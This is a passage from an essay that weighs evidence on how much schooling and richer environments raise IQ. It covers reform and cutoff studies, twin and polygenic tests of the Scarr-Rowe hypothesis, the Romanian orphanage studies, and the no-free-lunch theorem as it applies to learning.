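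Researchers can't randomly assign children to leave school early, so they need another way to separate the effect of school from this selection. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines results from three research designs that try to do this.

### Earlier scores, new laws and birthdays

The simplest design compares people who had the same test score at about age 12 but then got different amounts of schooling. Researchers test them again as adults to see whether those who stayed in school longer score higher.

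One weakness is that no lottery or law decided who got the extra schooling, so ambition or family money could explain both the schooling and the later score. Another is that a childhood test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose that future leavers have an average true ability of 100 and future stayers 110, that true ability accounts for 80 percent of the variance in scores within each group, and that schooling has no effect. If a leaver and a stayer both scored 105 on the childhood test, the leaver probably had some good luck, and the best estimate of his true ability is 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 104. The stayer probably had some bad luck, and his best estimate is 110 − 0.8 × 5 = 106. On a later test the stayer will score two points higher on average, and a researcher who assumes they started out equal will attribute the difference to schooling.

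Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, raise this objection to the usual estimate of about one IQ point per year of higher education. They find a smaller effect after allowing for unreliable tests. They also note that a poor adult test can lower the estimate, as in the 1970 British Cohort Study, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had analyzed for their paper.

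The second design is a natural experiment, which uses a law, date or accident that assigned people to conditions almost at random. When a government raises the school-leaving age, some pupils get more schooling only because of when they were born or where they live. Researchers divide the resulting change in scores by the change in years of school. The estimates tend to be imprecise because a new law changes the schooling of only some pupils. A reform may also change what schools teach, not only how long pupils stay.

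The third design relies on birthday cutoffs for starting school. Two children born a day apart can be in different grades, so one has had an extra year of school at almost the same age. Few children are born that close to the cutoff, so researchers estimate how scores rise with age within each grade and extend that line across the cutoff. Suppose the oldest pupils in a grade score 4 points more than the youngest, and the next grade up averages 12 points more. A year of age then accounts for 4 of the 12 points and the year of school for the other 8. Cahan and Cohen found a similar ratio in the best-known study of this kind, published in 1989. Among more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age on test scores.

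The calculation works only if the age trend continues across the cutoff and families obey the rule. German families have some freedom not to obey it. Roden, Wattie and colleagues (2026), in *Assigned vs. observed relative age*, tested 583 primary school pupils, some of whom had started school a year early. Early entrants in third grade did better than second graders of the same age, by 0.66 standard deviations on a test of attention and 1.26 on a test of processing speed. Some of this may be the effect of the extra year. But parents and kindergarten teachers had picked out these children as advanced, so a researcher who treated them as ordinary third graders would attribute to schooling a difference that came partly from selection. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left out five cutoff studies that didn't report dealing with such problems.

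Even with careful record-keeping, the cutoff design measures only the advantage of being a year ahead at about age 10, because children who miss the cutoff get the same year of school twelve months later. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the advantage lasted into adulthood.

### Norway's two extra years

Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Children started at seven, so the reform mainly affected those aged about 14 to 16. More than 500 municipalities adopted it in different years, which created a natural experiment. Brinch and Galloway compared the change in test scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change over the same period in those that had not, so a national rise in scores would cancel out. The scores came from the military test that Norwegian men took at about 19, and the main analysis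 covered 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958.

The reform raised the average man's schooling by 0.163 years and his IQ by 0.603 points. If schooling was the only route by which it affected IQ, a year of school was worth

$$\frac{0.603}{0.163} \approx 3.7 \text{ IQ points}$$

Two more compulsory years raised the average score so little because most boys were already staying on. If every boy the reform affected stayed the full two extra years, these boys were only about 8 percent of the total, and each scored about 7.4 points higher as a result.

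The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1.9 to 5.5 points per extra year of school. When Brinch and Galloway changed their assumptions about local trends and about which men to include, the estimate moved between 2.4 and 4.7. They also tested fake reform dates two years before and two years after the real one, and neither showed a statistically significant effect, which is mostly reassuring. But the earlier date was associated with a drop of 0.4 points, about two-thirds the size of the real reform's effect and not very far from significance, so the reform's timing may not have been completely unrelated to local trends.

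A more serious problem is that the reform also changed the curriculum. Before it, the academic middle school was often too far away for rural children, and the main alternative offered practical courses, mostly a year long. Afterward, everyone took a standard curriculum in grades 8 and 9. The figure of 3.7 is calculated as if the whole gain came from longer schooling, but some of it may have come from a richer curriculum. This matters little to the question of whether environments matter, since both are changes in the environment, but another year of the old schooling might have raised scores less.

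Brinch and Galloway attribute over a third of the Flynn effect in these cohorts, a rise of about 1.6 points, to the reform. That share is probably somewhat too high, because about a quarter of the men lived in places where the reform came too early or too late to affect the difference between the 1950 and 1958 cohorts.

### Results from 42 datasets

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob collected 142 estimates from 42 datasets, covering 615,812 people. The three designs gave quite different answers.

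| Design | Datasets | People | Average age at later test | IQ points per year of school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling for earlier scores | 10 | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Changes in compulsory schooling | 12 | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Birthday cutoffs | 20 | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

All three effects are statistically significant, and correcting for journals' possible preference for positive results lowers them only to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also give an overall average of 3.4 points, but it is hard to interpret because it mixes the temporary lead of a 10-year-old with the gain that remains half a century after schooling.

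The choice of tests explains part of the high figure for cutoff studies. Of their 86 estimates, 38 came from tests of reading, arithmetic, science and other material that schools teach directly. A year of school raised scores on these tests by 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others. Lessons in a subject should improve scores in that subject, so 3.8 is the more informative number. In the reform studies the gains were 2.8 and 1.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

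The gains seem to last. In studies that control for earlier scores, the benefit of a year of school shrinks from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83, but reform studies show no decline with age. Ritchie and colleagues describe a British reform that required pupils from 1947 to stay in school until 15 instead of 14. At around age 70, the men it affected scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests of memory and mental control. That estimate is much larger than most others, and I would not rely on it alone, but the gain lasted, unlike the effects of preschool programs on IQ, which mostly fade.

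Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that the effect of schooling lasts because schooling leads to more complex jobs, which keep the skills in use. Flynn and Dickens described this kind of feedback. Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi (2026), in *Schooling and adult cognitive skills*, found some support for this explanation by linking 75 reforms in 21 European countries to the numeracy and literacy scores of 80,066 adults aged 25 to 65. A year of schooling raised both scores by about 0.2 standard deviations or slightly more, or three to four IQ points. It also raised the chance of having a professional or managerial job by 7 percentage points and increased how much people used numeracy and literacy at work. The data can't separate the skill gained at school from the skill gained in the job that followed.

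The pandemic let researchers test the effect of losing schooling instead of gaining it. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*, tested 424 German secondary pupils in August and September 2020. They matched 104 of these pupils by age, sex, grade and type of class with pupils who had taken the same test in 2002. The matched 2020 group averaged 104.7, which was 7.6 points below the 2002 group's 112.3. In special classes for the gifted, the 2020 pupils scored 6.5 points lower than a 2012 group from the same four schools.

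These gaps are too large for lost schooling to explain. The pupils had been out of the classroom for about three months, with assignments at home. Even at the cutoff studies' 5.2 points a year, three months with no teaching would lower scores by about 1.3 points. Stress and isolation may have lowered scores as well, and the groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed, such as family background. When Breit and colleagues retested the 2020 pupils in July 2021, scores had risen by about as much as people usually gain from taking a test twice, so the pupils had neither caught up nor fallen further behind. Because the pandemic affected every pupil, there was no comparison group, and Breit and colleagues make no causal claim.

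### Whose gains the reforms measure

Lengthening compulsory schooling has no effect on pupils who would have stayed anyway, so every study of such a reform measures the effect on pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as they could.

The British reform of 1972, which raised the leaving age from 15 to 16, shows how small this group can be. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, cite an estimate that a quarter of children would have left a year earlier without it. In their own data, from volunteers who are healthier and better off than the general population, the share was around 10 percent. If those people gained two IQ points each, the average of the whole sample would rise by 0.2. Dividing by the change in average schooling recovers the two points, but that is the effect on would-be leavers. It doesn't measure what a sixteenth or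 seventeenth year of education does for a student who always meant to go to university.

This matters because Chollet's claim that environment limits intelligence was about very smart people in a modern society. Students who would otherwise have left school clearly still had more to gain from it, but the reforms provide no evidence on whether the strongest students do.

### Particular skills or general ability

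A rise in IQ could mean that pupils became better at reasoning in general, or that they learned several useful skills that the test happens to measure. Ritchie, Bates and Deary tried to distinguish these explanations by studying 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area, all born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, before their schooling differed much. At about 70, they took ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other abilities, one of which was the test from age 11.

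As with the Flynn effect, a gain in *g* should raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. Ritchie and colleagues compared three statistical models, all of which adjusted for IQ at age 11. In the first, education affected the tests only through *g*. In the second, it affected *g* and also directly affected two of the tests. In the third, it directly affected individual tests but not *g*.

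The third model fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Education had direct effects on seven of the ten tests, with the largest on memory for a story. It had no detectable effect on the other three, which all involved holding digits, letters or positions in mind for a few seconds, sometimes while rearranging them. In the first model, where the effect had to go through *g*, one standard deviation more education was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more *g*, or just over two IQ points. Separate gains on individual tests explained the data better than this modest gain in *g*.

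I think this is good evidence against a uniform rise in *g*, but weaker evidence that the gains were narrow. The gains appeared on seven of the ten tests, which is a lot of specific skills. The second and third models were also nearly tied in one alternative analysis, which adjusted each test separately for IQ at 11. The study controls for earlier scores, so it has the weaknesses of that design.

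Swedish conscription provides a cleaner comparison. Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012), in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, used the fact that the army tested almost all 18-year-old men on dates that were effectively random, given their date of birth, home parish and expected graduation date, so otherwise similar men could have had different numbers of school days before the test. Ten extra school days raised scores on synonyms and technical comprehension by about one percent of a standard deviation, while extra days outside school had almost no effect. Cappellari and colleagues report that over a full school year this comes to 0.21 standard deviations for synonyms and 0.14 for technical comprehension, or about three and two IQ points. Extra school days had no effect on the spatial and logic tests, although scores rose a little with age.

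This agrees with the Scottish result, and it doesn't depend on who chose to stay in school. But it covers only a few weeks at the end of schooling, when pupils may already have learned whatever school teaches about abstract reasoning. The reform studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob collected mostly involve younger teenagers and whole years of school. Across those studies, schooling raised scores on tests of fluid ability by 2.3 points a year, so it probably does improve some kinds of reasoning. The gain for crystallized ability was 1.0 points a year, but that figure is based on only five estimates and the true gain could be zero. Most of the studies used single tests, which aren't enough to extract a general factor, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say they could not settle whether *g* rises.

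If schooling changes the learner as well as adding skills, the change might be visible in the brain. Judd and Kievit looked for such a change in brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. They compared people born just before and just after September 1, 1957, the cutoff for the 1972 reform. The extra year had no detectable effect on total brain volume, cortical thickness, cortical surface area, any of the other measures they had registered in advance, or any single brain region.

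They regard this as strong evidence against a lasting structural effect, but it is weaker than it looks because the reform affected only a small share of people. One of their main comparisons had about 600 people on each side of the cutoff, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If a tenth of the later group had an extra year of school, and it changed their brains by a sizeable 0.2 standard deviations, the two groups would differ by only 0.02 on average. The study can therefore rule out a dramatic effect, but not one in keeping with a gain of two or three IQ points, which might in any case involve changes too fine for a scanner to detect.

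### Whether the gains level off

None of these results shows how the fifteenth year of education compares with the eighth, and any claim about a cap depends on that comparison. Under the minimum rule, more schooling should stop helping once it reaches the learner's own limit, while the sum and product rules have no such point. An average gain of two points a year is consistent with all three rules. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob thought the benefit might well shrink and reach a plateau, but in 2018 they knew of no rigorous natural experiment that had tested this.

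*The influence of educational attainment on intelligence* (Hegelund, Grønkjær and colleagues, 2020) followed 7,389 Danish men born in 1953 who had taken an intelligence test at 12 and another for the draft board. The benefit of additional education varied with its length but did not level off until a total of 17 years, which includes several years at university. Men with low scores at 12 gained the most.

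This is a direct answer, but it comes from the weakest of the three designs. An imperfect childhood test makes schooling look useful even when it isn't, as in the example of the leaver and the stayer. If the men who studied longest also differed most in ability to begin with, this error would grow with every year of education, and a true plateau at 12 years could look like a steady rise.

Cappellari and colleagues used education reforms to estimate how much completing a university degree raises numeracy and literacy. Graduates had about five more years of schooling than non-graduates, so they compared the effect of a degree with five times the effect of an average year. The degree's estimated effect was twice as large, which would suggest that gains grow at university rather than level off. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate is hard to believe. Five average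 years add about 1.2 standard deviations, so a degree would have to add about 2.4, or 36 points on an IQ scale. When they looked only at reforms that widened access to university, the estimated gain was a more plausible 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations per year, and the true gain could have been zero.

Weaker evidence suggests that schooling still helps people who already have a lot of it. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* and found that more education goes with higher ability at all levels of education, including to some degree at university, though selection accounts for part of this. In Sweden, men with good grades gained as much from extra school days as men with poor grades, so the better students could still benefit from school at 18, at least in vocabulary and technical knowledge.

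Even if a natural experiment found a plateau, it would need careful interpretation, because years of school are a crude measure of richness. A law student may learn plenty in their seventeenth year of school but almost nothing that helps with a matrices test, so their scores would plateau. Lövdén and colleagues point out that the quality of schooling may matter as much as its length, and that researchers have studied quality far less.

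## Whether richer environments widen the gap between learners

The minimum, sum and product rules all allow for an average gain from schooling, but they differ in who gains. If a poor environment caps ability, learners who grow up in it should end up much alike whatever their natural ability, and a better environment should let the stronger ones pull ahead. This would be a gene-environment interaction, where the effect of a genetic difference depends on the environment. Under the sum rule there is no interaction, because a genetic advantage adds the same number of points in every environment.

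### Bright and dull rats in three kinds of cage

The best-known demonstration of such an interaction comes from rats. Psychologists at McGill University had bred two strains, one from rats that made few errors in mazes and one from rats that made many. In *Effects of Enriched and Restricted Early Environments on the Learning Ability of Bright and Dull Rats* (1958), Cooper and Zubek kept young rats from both strains in enriched or restricted cages for 40 days after weaning. The enriched cages had ramps, tunnels, swings, mirrors and bells. The restricted cages had only a food box and a water pan. Cooper and Zubek then counted the rats' errors on a standard series of maze problems. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment on rats of the same strains from ordinary laboratory cages.

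| Cage | Errors, bright strain | Errors, dull strain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169.7 | 169.5 | about 0 |
| Normal | 117.0 | 164.0 | 47.0 |
| Enriched | 111.2 | 119.7 | 8.5 |

The results from the restricted and normal cages fit the minimum rule well. In restricted cages, breeding made no difference to the number of errors. Bright rats in normal cages made 53 fewer errors than bright rats in restricted ones, while the difference for dull rats was only about 5, as if the restricted cages had held back only the rats with more potential.

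In enriched cages, the dull rats made 44 fewer errors than in normal cages and the bright rats made only 6 fewer, so the gap between them nearly closed. None of the three simple rules predicts this, because under all of them the stronger learner's lead stays the same or grows when the environment improves.

The maze may have been too easy to show how much the enriched bright and dull rats differed. Even a very clever rat makes some errors in a maze it has never seen, and 111 errors may be close to the fewest possible on this series. If so, the enriched bright rats could have been much better learners than the enriched dull ones and still had similar scores, just as good and excellent students get similar marks on an easy exam. Cooper and Zubek raised this possibility themselves. Their data can't settle it, but testing the rats on a harder maze could have.

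The same doubt applies to the high error scores. The dull rats did almost as badly in normal cages as in bare ones, so about 170 errors may be the worst a rat can do on these problems. In that case, the two strains might also have differed in the bare cages without the test showing it. The groups were also small, with 9 to 13 rats each.

"Bright" here meant good at mazes. When researchers gave other tasks to descendants of a similar pair of strains from Berkeley, the supposedly dull rats were consistently better at telling visual patterns apart. The McGill experiment is still good evidence that how much a set of genes helps can depend on the environment. It is weaker evidence of a cap, because in both conditions where the strains' scores converged, the test may have been unable to detect a remaining difference.

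### Twins from poor and affluent families

The human version of this idea is the Scarr-Rowe hypothesis, named after the psychologists Sandra Scarr and David Rowe. It predicts that the heritability of IQ is higher in advantaged families because children there have the chance to develop their potential. Researchers usually measure advantage by socioeconomic status, or family status for short, which combines factors such as parents' income, education and occupation.

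Twins make this testable. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds of twins share a home. If identical twins are much more alike than fraternal ones, genes are the likely reason. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability:

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

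Turkheimer, Haley and colleagues (2003), in *Socioeconomic status modifies heritability of IQ in young children*, estimated heritability in 319 pairs of American seven-year-old twins. A quarter of the families had incomes below the poverty line, whereas most twin studies include few very poor families. In the lower-status half of the sample, IQ scores correlated at 0.68 for identical twins and 0.63 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.10. In the higher-status half, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51, which gives a heritability of 0.72. The twins' shared environment accounted for 58 percent of the variance in IQ in the lower-status half and 15 percent in the higher-status half.

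This is close to what the minimum rule predicts. If a poor home caps ability, two children in it end up equally limited whether or not they have the same genes, so fraternal twins should be nearly as alike as identical ones. In a home that limits no one, ability depends on each child's own potential, and fraternal twins should differ more. A cap shrinks the difference between children in the same environment, but poor children as a group could still have very different scores because some poor homes offer more than others.

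But the study was small. If the identical twins were split evenly, each half had only 57 pairs, which gives each heritability estimate a margin of error of 0.3 to 0.4. The difference between the two estimates is still hard to attribute to chance. The interaction was statistically significant for full-scale and nonverbal IQ, but not for verbal IQ. Family status also partly reflects the parents' genes, so the two groups of children may have differed genetically as well as in their surroundings.

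### Mixed results since 2003

Tucker-Drob and Bates (2016) combined the available studies in *Large Cross-National Differences in Gene × Socioeconomic Status Interaction on Intelligence* to see whether the pattern was general. Their data covered 24,926 pairs of twins and siblings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Poverty Dampens Genetic Influence on IQ, in the US*. In American studies, genes mattered more in better-off families, and the effect was moderate. In Western Europe and Australia, the effect was zero or reversed.

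Some readers took the meta-analysis as a refutation of the 2003 study, which had the largest effect of all. In *The Tucker-Drob Bates Meta-analysis*, Turkheimer admits some personal attachment to the finding but notes that the American average stays above zero even without that study. This is a fair defense of the hypothesis, but not of the size of the original effect, because a first result that is also the most extreme is usually partly luck.

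One explanation for the difference between countries is that poor children in Europe and Australia have better access to schools and health care, so few of them live in conditions bad enough to suppress genetic differences. This is plausible, but not all the evidence fits. *Does the heritability of cognitive abilities vary as a function of parental education?* (2018), a paper on German twins, mentions a study of conscripts in Norway that found an interaction between genes and parents' education, even though Norway has a generous welfare state.

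*Socioeconomic status and genetic influences on cognitive development* (2017) found no sign that genes mattered more in better-off families in Florida. Figlio, Freese and colleagues matched birth records to school test scores for twins and siblings born there between 1994 and 2002. This was the largest and most diverse test of the hypothesis up to then, in a state with a lot of poverty. The records didn't show which twins were identical, so the researchers compared same-sex pairs, some of whom are identical, with opposite-sex pairs, who never are. Each pair was less informative as a result, but there were thousands of them. The study also used school tests in reading and mathematics rather than IQ tests, which could have affected the result.

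The Scarr-Rowe hypothesis is about heritability, the share of variance due to genetic differences, which can change for reasons unrelated to a cap on ability. Suppose genetic differences produce a variance of 120 among both affluent and poor children, but poor children's surroundings vary more, so the environment adds 105 among the poor and only 60 among the affluent. Heritability is then 120/180, or 0.67, among the affluent and 120/225, or 0.53, among the poor, even though poverty has not suppressed any genetic differences.

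British twins seem to fit this description. Hanscombe, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2012), in *Socioeconomic Status (SES) and Children's Intelligence (IQ)*, studied 8,716 pairs and found that family status changed the size of the environmental part of the variance but not the genetic part. In Australia, Bates, Hansell and colleagues (2016), in *When does socioeconomic status (SES) moderate the heritability of IQ?*, found no interaction between genes and family status for IQ among 1,176 pairs of adolescents. But a study of 1,702 adult twins, *Childhood Socioeconomic Status Amplifies Genetic Effects on Adult Intelligence*, found that the genetic part grew in proportion to the twins' family status in childhood. A cap would produce growth in the genetic part, but steady growth in proportion to richness fits the product rule better than the minimum rule, under which the growth should stop once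 the environment is good enough.

The newest large American result also favors Scarr and Rowe. Norbom, Eilertsen and colleagues (2025), in *Socioeconomic context influences the heritability of child cortical structure*, estimated heritability from the DNA of 9,080 ten-year-olds, including 2,544 with a sibling in the study. The heritability of general cognitive ability was 0.57 overall and rose with family socioeconomic status. Genetic differences had larger effects among better-off children, and environmental differences had smaller ones.

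Yet overall differences in ability were larger among the poorer children. Most of the additional variation came from influences that siblings don't share, and among the poorest children these outweighed genes. In the 2003 study, the shared home mattered most. A cap set by the home should make siblings more alike, so the new result fits that explanation less well, although the new study had too few siblings to measure the effect of a shared home precisely. Norbom and colleagues suggest that harmful events may be more common in poor families and affect individual children differently.

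### Results from genetic scores

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also been able to test for interactions with a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of variants in a person's DNA, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in a very large sample. They can use these scores to check whether the same genetic advantage has a larger effect in a better environment. A British study, *Predicting educational achievement from DNA*, found that the difference in general cognitive ability between children with high and low scores was about the same in rich and poor families.

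Ghirardi, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2024) made a more thorough attempt with Dutch twins, siblings and parents in *Interaction of family SES with children's genetic propensity for cognitive and noncognitive skills*. A polygenic score's link to education can partly reflect the home, because parents pass on their genes and also create a home influenced by those genes. The researchers therefore compared children from different families, then siblings within a family, and then children while holding their parents' genetic scores constant. They ran all three comparisons with genetic scores for cognitive and noncognitive skills and seven educational outcomes, from primary school grades to final qualifications, for a total of 42 analyses.

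In 39 of the 42 analyses, a high genetic score made less difference in families with better-educated parents, the opposite of the Scarr-Rowe prediction. Only seven of these results were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and only three under a stricter correction. The analyses also overlap, so the 39 results aren't independent. But if there were a cap, most results should go in the other direction. Ghirardi and colleagues think affluent parents may compensate for a child's difficulties, for example by paying for tutoring or pushing for a more academic school.

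The outcome measures may also have a ceiling, as the maze might. Scores on the Dutch school-leaving test at age 12 stop at 550, and no school track is higher than the pre-university one. An able child from an affluent family may already be at the top, where these measures can't detect further advantages. This wouldn't explain all the results, but it would bias them in the direction Ghirardi and colleagues found.

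Better schools may also narrow the gap. *Gene-environment interaction analysis of school quality and educational inequality* (2024) reviews earlier work with polygenic scores and reports that children with lower scores tended to benefit more from schools with high achievement or well-off pupils. It warns that better-off parents choose those schools, so the effect might come from the family.

Whether genes matter more in richer environments can depend on which children researchers study. *Aetiologies of basic biliteracy difficulties in Hong Kong Chinese children* (2025) reports a twin study that grouped children by their reading and writing in Chinese and English. With higher family status, genes contributed more to being in a high-achieving group but less to being in a group with difficulties. A good home might remove some children's difficulties while letting others excel. An average over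 all children would miss this because the two effects partly cancel.

### School, family and genes in the same children

Family status is a poor proxy for the environment because it is correlated with parents' genes. Schooling is a better one because a birthday cutoff determines much of how many years of school a child has had by a given age. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used this cutoff to study schooling, family status and a polygenic score for cognitive performance together. The data covered 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11, in grades 3 to 5, and came from the same research project that Norbom and colleagues later used.

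All three influences had clear separate effects. The table gives them in IQ points, converted from standard deviations.

| Ability | One year of school | One standard deviation of family status | One standard deviation of genetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystallized (vocabulary and reading) | 3.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Fluid | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Working memory | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Of these effects, the effect of schooling is the one we can most confidently attribute to the environment. When Judd and colleagues compared siblings in 392 families, the genetic score's effect on crystallized ability was about half as large within families as between them. Some of the apparent genetic advantage therefore probably comes from growing up with certain parents.

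They then tested for interactions and found no significant ones. A year of school helped children with high and low genetic scores about equally, and it helped poor and better-off children about equally. Genetic scores also mattered about equally at every level of family status. A further analysis put nearly all interactions below 0.05 standard deviations, or three-quarters of an IQ point. The exceptions were those between schooling and the genetic score for fluid ability and working memory, which might be slightly larger.

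The sum rule describes this well. The minimum rule does not easily explain why schooling and genetic scores both mattered, because if the same factor had limited nearly all these children, only that factor would have made a difference. The minimum rule could still hold if schooling limited some children and ability limited others. But the children limited by schooling would tend to be the abler ones, so schooling should have done more for those with high genetic scores.

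However, the missing interaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the polygenic score is a poor measure of ability. Suppose school does limit the abler half of the children, who gain 0.28 standard deviations in fluid ability from an extra year, while the others gain nothing. The average gain is then 0.14, as Judd and colleagues found. The polygenic score predicts at most about a tenth of the variation in cognitive performance, which is a correlation of about 0.3. About 62 percent of the children who score one standard deviation above average on it would therefore be in the abler half, and children with that score would gain 0.17 on average. The interaction would be only 0.03, which the study can't exclude.

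The study can't exclude the product rule either. If a good genetic score makes a child 5 percent more skilled, the product rule implies that the child gains 5 percent more from a year of school, or 0.147 standard deviations instead of 0.14. No study of this size could detect that difference. Judd and colleagues add that small interactions could accumulate. An interaction of 0.02 a year, which they couldn't rule out, would add up to 0.1 over five years. The feedback between ability and environment that Flynn and Dickens describe would also tend to accumulate this way.

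The study is good evidence against a cap that limits most American children in those grades, but not against one that limits some of them. Norbom and colleagues did find an interaction with family status in the same group of children, most likely because they estimated the combined influence of all common genetic variants, while a polygenic score captures only a small part of it. The score's weights also come mostly from people of European descent in better-off areas, and the method that produces them is built to find variants whose effects add up. The score could therefore easily miss a variant that matters only in some environments.

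Judd and colleagues also had to leave out 1,086 children without DNA data, who were poorer on average. All the children in the study were in school, and presumably few had lived in conditions like those in the restricted cages.

### Children who grew up in institutions

Romanian orphanages under Nicolae Ceaușescu came much closer. Infants spent most of the day in cots, with few toys and little conversation, and one caregiver often looked after a dozen or more children. After the regime fell in December 1989, families in other countries adopted many of them. The English and Romanian Adoptees study, led by the psychiatrist Michael Rutter, followed 165 children who came to England before they were three and a half, along with 52 children adopted within Britain before they were six months old.

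Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution in their first weeks, and hardly any could leave before the revolution. How long a child stayed therefore depended mainly on the child's age in December 1989. This variation in length of stay is something of a natural experiment, because families didn't simply pick out the most promising children early.

Many of the children were severely delayed on arrival. Those who arrived before six months of age caught up almost completely. At age 11, children who had arrived later scored about 15 IQ points lower on average than this group, despite at least seven years in a good home. Among the later arrivals, age at arrival made little further difference to IQ.

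The late arrivals continued to recover into their early twenties. Low IQ had been much more common among them than in the British group at ages 6 and 11, but by then it was about as rare. Fewer people took part at that age, though, and a fall in very low scores doesn't mean that the averages had become equal. Brain scans at about the same age also showed a lasting difference, with the Romanian adoptees' brains 8.6 percent smaller on average, and smaller still in those who had spent longer in institutions.

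The Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned children to foster care at random, which was possible because Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time. American researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from the city's institutions and placed half of them with foster families whom the project trained and paid. The other half received the usual care. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81.0, compared with 73.3 for the other half and 109.3 for children from the same city who had never lived in an institution.

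The researchers assigned children to foster homes at random, so the difference of nearly 8 points is an effect of the environment. It may be an underestimate, because many children in the other group later left their institutions too, and the researchers still counted them as receiving usual care. The remaining 28-point gap with the city's other children is harder to interpret. Those children had different parents, and their mothers were often healthier during pregnancy, so institutions can't have caused all of it.

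Early placement seemed to help most. At four and a half, children placed in foster care before they were two had average IQs in the mid-80s, while those placed after two and a half averaged 71.5, no better than the group in usual care. However, age at placement was not randomly assigned, and its effect was less clear when the children were older. The benefit of foster care itself lasted to age 18, when those assigned to it still scored about 9 points higher than those assigned to usual care.

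These results strongly support the claim that a child needs certain input to develop normally. If deprivation only capped development, children should rise to their own level as soon as their environment improved. Infants who left within six months apparently did. For the rest, deprivation seems to have changed the learner as well, so that the same good home later helped them less. Even the children who had spent longest in Romanian institutions differed widely. At 11, some had normal or even high scores and others were severely impaired. These studies are too small to tell how much of that variation was genetic.

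### Whether there is a threshold

Scarr and Jensen both suggested in 1981 that the environment matters a lot below some adequate level and little above it. Turkheimer told Education Week (2003) that "Once you're put into an adequate environment, your genes start to take over". A threshold would explain why interactions are easier to find in the United States than in countries with less poverty, and why Judd and colleagues found none among ordinary schoolchildren. It would not easily explain the results from Florida and Norway.

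The large effects of institutions don't prove that there is a threshold. In the American data, one standard deviation of family status is associated with roughly 3 to 4 IQ points. If a Romanian orphanage was four standard deviations worse than an average home, a linear relationship would predict a loss of 12 to 16 points, about what the adoption study found. Nobody knows how many standard deviations worse the orphanages were, because family status and institutional care have no common scale. The sharp difference between children who left before and after six months is better evidence for a threshold, but for one in how long deprivation lasts rather than in how rich the environment has to be.

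The other half of the idea, that differences above the threshold matter little, is wrong for schooling. Norwegian teenagers, Swedish 18-year-olds with good grades and American fourth-graders all gained from more schooling, and few of them were deprived. The idea may be closer to true for homes and for the basic conditions a brain needs to develop. Even then, the environment would limit neglected infants and perhaps the poorest families, whereas Chollet's claim was about very smart people in modern societies. None of these studies includes an environment much richer than a good home and a good school, so they can't show what very smart people would gain from one.

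## How much a training environment can teach in principle

Researchers can work out how much the best possible learner could learn from a given environment, even though they can't raise children in one far richer than a good home and a good school. Some of the mathematical results that seem to limit this amount do limit it.

### Learning in a world without patterns

Chollet's 2017 essay relied on the no-free-lunch theorem. The version that matters for learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996, concerns yes-or-no classification problems. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem, every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on examples it hasn't seen if all possible problems count equally.

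Suppose a learner has seen a coin land heads ten times in a row and has to predict the eleventh flip. Only two sequences of 11 flips start with ten heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all sequences are equally likely, then ten heads in a row, or even a thousand, are no evidence about the next flip.

All sequences of flips are equally likely only if every coin is fair. If coins can be biased, and every bias is equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 11/12 after ten heads. Allowing for bias adds little to the total penalty if the coin turns out to be fair. When 100 flips include 50 heads, a predictor that always assigns heads a probability of one-half has a total penalty of 100 bits, and Laplace's rule has 103. With 90 heads, the first predictor's penalty is still 100 bits, but Laplace's rule has a penalty of only about 51.

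In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky uses this kind of reasoning to rank predictors by generality. Laplace's rule is more general than any fixed guess because it can learn whatever bias the coin has. But on a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails, it settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person sees the pattern and becomes almost certain of each flip. A learner that considered every program that might have produced the sequence, and favored the short ones, would be more general still, though nobody could run it. None of these predictors beats guessing when averaged over all conceivable sequences, but in a world with regularities, the more general ones do well in more environments.

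Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data is full of regularities. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most one random string in 2⁹⁹ can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string, yet the labels in ordinary datasets compress well. The researchers also rearranged tables of flight delays and online clicks into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks still generalized, so even unrelated problems seem to share some structure that a single learner can use.

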